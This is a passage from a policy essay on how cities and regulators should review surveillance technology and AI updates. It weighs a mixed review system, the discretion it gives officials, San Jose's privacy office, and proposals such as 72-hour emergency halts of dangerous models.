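Companies and police departments can fairly object that a mixed system requires them to go through both a platform review and a capability review. In the example, the mixed system takes more than three times as long as the yearly review alone, but about a quarter as long as reviewing every update. Whether it adds to the burden therefore depends on what it replaces.

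Some of the duplication is avoidable. ARI would let a developer satisfy a state requirement by obeying a federal one that covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. San Jose lets one protocol cover similar projects. But this also let the plate reader network triple under an old protocol, so a city that does the same should limit growth under one protocol, for example by requiring a new review whenever the number of cameras doubles.

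### Who decides which changes matter?

A more serious objection is that mixed systems give officials a lot of discretion. San Jose's privacy office weighs a project's risks against its "civic value", and sensible people could disagree about both. The city also has a taskforce of outside privacy advisers, but a spokesperson told VICE that it "is not an approval body". Emails that VICE obtained showed the city ignoring the advisers and clashing with them (*The Capital of Silicon Valley Is Ignoring Its Privacy Experts*).

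Detailed rules remove discretion, but they go out of date. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that regulators of advanced AI begin with broad principles, supervise closely how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as they learn. They acknowledge that principles cost more to enforce and that regulators have limited expertise. Their approach therefore needs a well-staffed regulator, and San Francisco's experience suggests a government may not provide one.

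Lawmakers can also limit discretion without removing it. ARI's blueprint would let senior officials halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A city could list a few capabilities that must always go to the council, such as searching for people by appearance, and let its privacy office screen everything else. It could also publish the updates that staff dismissed, with a sentence explaining each decision, so residents could challenge a mistake before the next yearly review.
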